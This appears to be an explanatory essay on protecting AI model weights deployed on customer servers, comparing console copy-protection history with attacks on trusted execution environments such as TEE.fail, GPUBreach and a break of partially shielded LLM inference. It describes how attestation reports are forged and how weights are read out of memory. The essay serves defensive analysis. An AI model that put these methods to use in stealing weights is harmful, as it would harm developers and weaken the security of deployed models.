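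| Xbox One, original model | November 2013 | March 2026 | Over 12 years | Power disturbed during start-up |
| Ultra HD Blu-ray on PCs | 2016† | 2017† | About a year† | Unclear at first, later flaws in SGX |
| Mining limiter, first card | February 2021† | March 2021† | About 3 weeks† | Nvidia released a driver without it |
| Mining limiter, revised | May 2021† | May 2022† | About a year, partly bypassed sooner† | Mining programs worked round it |

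Good design explains part of why the Xbox One went unbroken for twelve years, and a lack of interest in breaking it probably explains much of the rest. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026) points out that Microsoft offered a developer mode in which owners could run their own apps, including emulators for older consoles, so many hobbyists saw no need to jailbreak it. By general accounts most of its games also came out for PCs, where they were easier to copy.

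Newer consoles suggest that a modern console's security does not normally last twelve years. In October 2026, *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026) reported a video of an apparent attack on the PlayStation 5's newest software. Two days later, *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported that somebody had broken the security of the Switch 2, which had been on sale for about 16 months, with help from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Both reports are tentative, and the Switch 2 break has limitations. But if AI tools take over some of the patient work that Gaasedelen did by hand, attackers are likely to break sooner the protections that have survived because few people had time to attack them.

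Microsoft's $600 target also depends on each pirate needing a modified console to play copied games, which means the attack has to be cheap enough to repeat in every home. An attack on weights only has to succeed once, because stolen weights run on any suitable chips. The 3mdeb notes mention a group that bought several Xboxes, scraped the chip away layer by layer and worked out where to drill to disable its defences. Chen did not count this as a threat to his console, since it is far too expensive a way to save $60 on a game, but it would seem cheap to somebody who wanted a file that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

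### Attacks on servers

Server chips had a better reputation, partly because attacking them looked expensive. An earlier research group had estimated that equipment for eavesdropping on a server's memory cost about $170,000. In the autumn of 2025, three attacks showed that this figure was far too high. The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, were published about a month before the third and worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The device for Battering RAM reportedly cost about $50.

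The third attack, *TEE.fail*, from October 2025, also works on DDR5, the current type of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. The equipment sits between the processor and the memory and records the encrypted data passing between them. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which the machine's owner already does.

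The attack works because chipmakers, to gain speed, designed these chips so that the same data in the same place in memory always encrypts to the same scrambled value. An observer can't read the values directly but can notice when one repeats. If the observer learns from another source what one value stands for, they can recognize that data whenever the value reappears in the same place.

The older version of SGX, for ordinary PCs, used a stronger method but could protect only about 512 megabytes, while the server version covers up to a terabyte. Mistral Large 4's weights are about two thousand times the size of the PC version's limit. Chuang and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to provide the stronger protection at the larger size.

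By watching these repetitions, they recovered the key an Intel processor uses to sign its reports. The machine had every available update, and Intel's system rated it fully trusted. With that key they could sign false reports on any computer. They also defeated AMD's version on its newest server chips. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted data from a hostile operating system, but it doesn't hide the data from someone tapping the wires.

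The researchers passed Nvidia's check without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. They presented a genuine report from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as though it came from their own. Their programs then ran with no protection, even though the checks had passed.

### What a false report would release

For weights, this matters when the developer decides whether to send the decryption key. A bank that held one processor's signing key could forge that processor's report and borrow one from an AI chip. The developer would see valid signatures and matching fingerprints, and would send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The bank could then copy the decrypted weights from memory.

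Chuang and colleagues attacked two applications, a tool for running programmers' notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, but did not try this with a commercial model. Both applications relied on a popular kit for running programs inside Intel's protected machines. A careful developer might add checks that the kit did not make.

Another of their targets, Secret Network, more closely resembles a set of weights. It is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and it promises to keep the contents of its contracts private. All of these computers hold the same master key inside SGX. The researchers could have forged a report and asked for the key, but instead they extracted a private key from the protected area on one machine and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the private data of the whole network. Weights placed with several customers have the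 same weakness, because breaking into one customer's machine would expose them.

### Out of scope

Both chipmakers responded on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, meaning that Intel never promised to stop them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same of AMD's chips and adds that the company plans no mitigations. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that the technology is supposed to guard against attackers with physical access.

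The chipmakers have a fair point, because server TEEs were sold for cloud data centres, where the operator controls physical access. A customer who trusts Google's security and staff can reasonably ignore physical attacks. But many of the systems that Chuang and colleagues broke let strangers join from anywhere, a use the chips were never designed to protect.

That defence does not help a developer who sends weights to a bank or a ministry, because the customer then operates the machine. Nvidia says its AI chips should withstand an owner who attaches devices to the links between them. But the developer also relies on the processor's report, so the whole server is only as safe as the processor, and the processor's maker does not claim to protect against such owners.

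A software update won't repair the existing chips. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel called it impossible to change the memory encryption on current processors that way, and they expect attacks of this kind to work for the foreseeable future. The repairs available so far change whom the developer trusts:

- **Location checks** give the key only to servers that a cloud company or another trusted party confirms are in a secure building.
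- **Lists of approved chips** go further and release the key only to particular processors that somebody has confirmed are in a safe place. A signing key taken from any other processor is then useless.

Several blockchain projects were adopting both. A developer could use the second fairly easily, since it would know the serial number of every server it approved. Apple's rule that two independent vendors must vouch for the most sensitive software is also sensible, but the borrowed Nvidia report shows that two reports help only if the developer can tell they come from the same machine.

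### Attacks without a soldering iron

Anyone who shares a chip with the weights may be able to reach them too. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) attacked an Nvidia workstation card by rapidly reading some of its memory cells, which can disturb the electrical charge in neighbouring cells and change a stored bit. They used such changes to corrupt the tables that record which program may use which part of the memory. An ordinary program could then read everything on the card, and they read a language model's weights this way. They could also alter a model's calculations so that its accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero, and take over the whole computer.

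The attack needs a card with error correction switched off. Error correction catches such changes, but it can slow a card by up to 10% and uses 6% of its memory. The researchers found two cloud companies that rented out cards with it off by default. Nvidia has said that several newer generations may be vulnerable to such changes, but nobody had shown the attack on the type of memory in its main data-centre chips.

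GPUBreach did not test confidential computing, so it doesn't show that a protected chip would leak. It is still a warning, because the weights are unencrypted in a protected chip's memory, and the chip relies mainly on its own access controls to keep other programs out. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the model a whole chip to itself and turning on error correction, as a bank probably would anyway.

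The cheaper approach of shielding only part of a model came off worse. To stop customers from working out the hidden part, designers disguise the data that the TEE sends to the fast, unprotected chip. The TEE adds random noise m to the data a, and the fast chip computes

W(a + m) = Wa + Wm

The TEE then subtracts Wm and has the answer. Working out Wm for fresh noise takes as much calculation as the job the TEE was trying to hand over, so designers prepare a few noise patterns in advance, together with their results, and mix them in new proportions each time:

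m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + αₖnₖ

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that this shortcut defeats the protection. If there were only one pattern, the noise would move each point back and forth along a single line, and the point's position in every other direction would remain visible. With ten patterns and 4,000 numbers per token, the noise covers ten directions and leaves 3,990 exposed. An attacker who collects enough traffic can work out which ten directions the noise covers.

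Researchers recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model in about six minutes. The model is generally reported to have 32 layers, so recovering all of them at that speed would take a little over three hours. The researchers report that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. Earlier attacks on such designs mostly relied on statistical guesswork and a similar public model. This attack requires neither, and it works even if the trusted execution environment (TEE) itself functions perfectly. Designers could return to using fresh noise every time, but the TEE would then do the heavy calculation itself, and shielding only part of the model would save very little.

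### When the customers are few and known

A developer with fifty customers is still in a much better position than a film studio with fifty million. Almost none of the people who broke consoles had signed a contract with the maker, and nobody inspected their homes. A developer can choose its customers, keep ownership of the server and require a locked room with cameras. It can also send inspectors and refuse the key to any machine that has moved. Attacks like TEE.fail need somebody to open the server and attach a device, which is a serious risk for a bank employee. But according to the press account that Schneier quotes, the attack takes three minutes, so an inspection twice a year would be unlikely to catch one in progress.

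The earlier calculation for fifty buyers assumed a 1 in 100,000 chance that one of them could and would break the lock. For the servers that TEE.fail affects, the method is public and cheap, so most companies could find somebody able to use it. The relevant figure is now the chance that a customer, or one of its staff, would try and succeed. The table shows the chance that the weights stay exclusive, assuming the customers act independently.

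| Chance per customer | 5 customers | 50 customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 61% |
| 1 in 20 | 77% | 8% |

The percentages are illustrative, but they show why guards and contracts now add more protection than a slightly better chip. A bank earns nothing from publishing somebody else's model and could lose its licence and reputation. A chance of 1 in 1,000 seems plausible for a well-run bank that keeps the server in a guarded room, but 1 in 20 may be too low for a technology company that competes with the developer.

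The developer also needs the protection to hold for only a few months if free models catch up in about four. The PlayStation 3's protection lasted four years, which would be more than enough, but that period starts when the hardware goes on sale, and the weights may arrive much later. The original Xbox One held for twelve years, yet a game released for it in February 2026 was protected for only about a month. In 2026, a developer that placed a new model on a server affected by TEE.fail was relying on protection that others had already broken. The developer can replace the model in a day, but the customer may keep the server for five years.

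Revocation has the same limits here as it had with AACS. If the developer learns that a customer has extracted a model, it can refuse that customer the key to the next one, which is a serious threat to a company that depends on the newest model. But it cannot recall the extracted model, and it may never learn of the theft, because a forged attestation report looks the same as a genuine one.

Government customers are the hardest case because those best able to extract the weights are often the ones whose machines the developer can check least. A government can buy the same server on the open market and practise on it until the attack works. Its own guards watch the room where the developer's server is kept, and a developer that suspected theft would be unlikely to win in that government's courts. A ministry that handles classified material may also refuse to admit the developer's inspectors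 or connect the server to the internet, which would leave the developer unable to inspect the server, check its location or withdraw a key.
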